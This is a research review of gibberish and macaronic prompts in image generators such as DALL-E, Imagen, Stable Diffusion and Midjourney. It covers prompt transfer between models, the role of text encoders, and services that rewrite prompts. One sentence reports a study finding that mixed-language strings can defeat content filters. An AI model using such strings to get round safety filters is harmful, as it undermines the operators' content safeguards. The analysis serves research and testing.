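CLIP's text encoder accepts only entries from its own token list, so DALL-E mini can't be using it to read prompts. The butterflies from "maripofarterling" therefore don't depend on CLIP's tokens or encoder. Both models probably learned from web captions in several languages, where words like "mariposa" and "Schmetterling" appear next to pictures of butterflies. This is good evidence that fragments of real words matter.

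The mushrooms are harder to explain. The two butterfly strings draw on the same three words, and "farpapmaripterling" adds only the French "pap". DALL-E mini evidently linked at least one of the shared words with butterflies, so a lack of suitable captions can't fully explain the failure. The extra piece or the new order probably changed the tokens or how the encoder represented them. It may also matter that "maripofarterling" begins with six of the eight letters of "mariposa", while the other string has "marip" in the middle. Typing "maripo" alone into DALL-E mini would show whether the rest of the string contributes anything.

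Millière doesn't report trying "Apoploe vesrreaitais" on DALL-E mini. If it had produced birds there too, CLIP could not have been the only cause.

He suggests that larger models trained on more data may be more susceptible to macaronic strings, because they learn stronger links between word pieces and subjects across languages. His evidence is that some strings worked in DALL-E 2 but not in DALL-E mini, while the reverse didn't seem to happen. But this pattern could also result from developing the strings on DALL-E 2. Suppose that each model responds to half of all candidate strings, independently of the other. Out of 100 candidates, 25 would work in both models, 25 only in DALL-E 2, 25 only in DALL-E mini and 25 in neither. Someone who tests them on DALL-E 2 first and keeps only the successes would discard the 25 that work only in DALL-E mini and be left with 50 strings, half of which fail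 in DALL-E mini.

Millière doesn't say how he chose his strings, so this may not be what happened. Still, the two models differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture as well as size, and he acknowledges that these factors are hard to separate. A fairer test would compare several sizes of one model, trained on the same captions with the same tokenizer. It would also use strings built by a fixed procedure before anyone had seen any images.

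### Optimized prompts on a second model

Wen and colleagues describe prompts made of real tokens as portable. A learned vector works only with the encoder it was made for, but anyone can type a text prompt into another model, which splits it with its own tokenizer.

The image experiments only partly test whether gibberish prompts work on other models, because the search and the image generator used the same text encoder. They show that a prompt found with an encoder also works in a generator trained on that encoder's output. The only example given from a model outside this family is an optimized prompt that reproduced a well-known photograph in Midjourney.

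"Hard Prompts Made Easy" tested whether prompts transfer between language models. It used PEZ to find prompts that helped GPT-2 Large classify film reviews as positive or negative, then gave the five best prompts to other models. The table shows the percentage of reviews that each model classified correctly. For the last column, the search also rewarded text to which a language model assigns high probability.

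| Model | No added prompt | PEZ | PEZ, rewarded for natural text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (used for the search) | 80.8 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 73.9 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| T5-LM-XL | 52.8 | 61.1 | 63.3 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | 72.5 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | 58.7 | 71.7 | 72.4 |

The prompts raised accuracy in every model, by about 4 to 14 percentage points. The result for T5 is the most relevant here because several image generators use a T5 encoder. But one prompt printed by Wen and colleagues contains "negative", "immature" and "screenplay", so ordinary words may explain much of the improvement. The gains from more natural text are within the margin of error in this table. They were larger on a second task, sorting news articles by topic, where GPT-2 XL got 67.6% right with the more natural prompts and 59.5% with the others, though the results varied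 a lot between prompts.

*Discovering Universal Semantic Triggers for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) searched for trigger strings on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. Success on all three would show that each model has such strings, but not that the same strings work on all three.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2 would suit a transfer test because their text encoders use the same token list but were trained on different collections of captions. If a PEZ prompt found for version 2 also worked in version 1.5, its effect would not be specific to one encoder. Failure would show that a shared token list is not enough for a prompt to transfer. Some of the prompts should contain no recognizable words, since "campfire" will presumably produce a campfire in both models.

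### Imagen and encoders trained without pictures

Daras and Dimakis left open whether Imagen, Google's image generator from 2022, has a similar hidden vocabulary. Imagen's text encoder, T5, was trained on text alone, unlike CLIP's text encoder.

Imagen's text encoder, T5, therefore can't learn to link a gibberish string to pictures. The string could still produce birds, because T5 may have learned from written text that certain fragments occur in bird names, and so give "Apoploe" vectors somewhat like those of bird names. The image network, which was trained on captioned pictures, would then draw birds from those vectors. If "Apoploe vesrreaitais" worked in Imagen, CLIP's training on pictures would not be necessary for the effect. A failure would be harder to interpret, because Imagen also has a different token list and image network.

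No published test seems to answer the question. The closest evidence comes from language models that produce text. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) used an automatic search to build gibberish prompts that made language models return a text chosen in advance. Some of these prompts contained words related to the chosen text, or tokens from it. Their tokens were easier to predict from the preceding ones than tokens in random strings, but harder than tokens in natural text. So a network can respond reliably to unreadable text without having learned from pictures. But the prompts were found by searching on the models themselves, so their success is weak evidence of how T5 would treat a string copied from a DALL-E 2 picture.

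Researchers can also study the encoder's role by replacing it and leaving the image network alone. Struppek and colleagues retrained the encoder, and Matsuhira and colleagues used a sound-based one. Both changes altered what Stable Diffusion drew from unusual strings. But both teams trained the new encoder for that purpose, so the experiments show only that an encoder can determine what a strange string produces.

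### Encoders in newer image generators

Newer image generators often have a language model as their text encoder, alone or next to CLIP. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) lists the encoders of three open models:

- Stable Diffusion 3.5 has two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL.
- FLUX has T5-XXL.
- Qwen-Image has Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that can also take images as input and answer questions.

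Stable Diffusion 3.5 would be especially useful for finding the source of a string's effect. An experimenter could give "Apoploe vesrreaitais" to the CLIP encoders and an empty prompt to T5, then do the reverse. Birds in only the first set of images would suggest that CLIP is the source, while birds in both would suggest something the encoders share, such as the fragments. No published tests of this kind appear to exist for T5 or language-model encoders.

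Knowing what an encoder represents may not be enough to predict the picture. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* studies prompts that mention something that should not be visible, for instance because the prompt says it doesn't exist or uses it as a figure of speech. Image generators often draw it anyway. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish these prompts from matching ones using only the encoder's vector for the word for the thing. The probe was right in 81% to 100% of cases when the thing didn't exist, was only in someone's mind or was figurative, but did little better than chance, at 53% to 62%, when the thing was merely out of view.

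When the probe worked, the encoder's output contained the information that the generator failed to use. How clearly the probe separated two prompts also poorly predicted how often the unwanted thing appeared, with correlations between −0.28 and 0.28. These were ordinary words, but the result is a reason for caution in research on gibberish, because even if T5 or Qwen2.5-VL represented "Apoploe" as an unknown word, the image network could still draw a bird.

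### Invented words in recent tests

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test invented words on image generators, and most of those use older models or services whose internals are secret. In the broadest, Simonen and colleagues studied default images in Midjourney and compared versions of the service. Versions 6.0 and 6.1 produced very similar default images for the same prompt. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 produced more surreal or abstract ones with similar motifs, such as portraits merged with plants or animals. In a much larger set of user-made pictures, the major versions mostly had different default images, though versions 3 and 4 shared some, probably because they shared training data.

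A gibberish string could therefore keep producing images of the same subject after a small update but stop when the developers train a new model, even if the string never had a meaning of its own. Simonen and colleagues expect default images to become rarer as models learn more words, but they didn't measure this.

One prompt in their survey of 48 people described a woman with a black raven on her head. When they replaced "raven" with the invented word "Greagoft", the image changed only slightly and looked almost as if a raven could still be there. This doesn't show that "Greagoft" means "raven", because the rest of the prompt still called for something black on a woman's head, and Midjourney's "Lady-Birdhead" default image already has a bird there.

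"Crungus" may be the invented word with the best evidence of working across models. According to *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, users discovered in 2022 that it produced the same distinctive creature with different seeds, models and platforms, but the paper gives no counts. In the paper's own experiment, which gave each word 16 seeds, "crungus" was one of four comparison words with known visual associations, and only "mushroom" scored perfectly for consistency. The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5, so despite the paper's 2026 date, it adds no evidence about models without CLIP.

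*MacPrompt* (2026) reports that mixed-language strings still evoke their concepts in Stable Diffusion and can defeat content filters.

### Services that rewrite the prompt

Some image services have a language model rewrite the user's request before the image generator receives it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-PE*, describe the process in two steps, which can be written without the aspect ratio and the written reasoning that their rewriter also produces:

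y ~ π(· | x)

I ~ G(· | y)

Here x is the user's request, π the rewriter, y the rewritten prompt, G the image generator and I the picture. The generator receives only y, so "Apoploe vesrreaitais" reaches it only if the rewriter copies the string into y.

Developers have a good reason to rewrite prompts. On a benchmark that scores picture quality, aesthetics and agreement with the request, among other things, Qwen-Image-2.1 scored 54.4 with the original requests, 60.3 with the smaller of two rewriters by Zhang and colleagues, and 62.2 with the larger one. HunyuanImage-2.1, ERNIE-Image and FLUX 3 Image Klein have their own rewriters.

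Zhang and colleagues trained a prompt rewriter to turn short requests into detailed captions of well-designed pictures. In a comparison on 1,000 requests, its prompts resembled the generator's training captions more closely than prompts from a general language model did. Such rewriting makes unusual text more like the text the generator was trained on. Any gibberish that remains will be part of a long description, whose familiar words may override it. Simonen and colleagues note that the rewriting in some commercial models already makes default images harder to detect.

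Rewriting changes the meaning of a consistent result as well. The probability of a picture given the typed string becomes a sum over all the prompts that the rewriter might produce:

P(I | x) = Σ_y G(I | y) · π(y | x)

Suppose a language model that rewrites prompts treats "Apoploe vesrreaitais" as a Latin name and describes a tropical bird 70% of the time and an orchid otherwise. An image generator that follows its prompts perfectly will draw birds 70% of the time, even if it has no association with the string. Each picture may also come from a different prompt, so the seeds no longer share one text embedding. Ten birds out of ten could mean only that the language model described a bird every time.

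Someone testing gibberish on a service that rewrites prompts would need to see the rewritten versions. It is easier to test the same string with and without rewriting on an open model, where the rewriter can be skipped, as Zhang and colleagues did to measure their baseline. If birds appear only with rewriting, they come from the language model's guess at what the string means. If they appear only without it, the string affects the generator directly, but users of the service would never see that effect.
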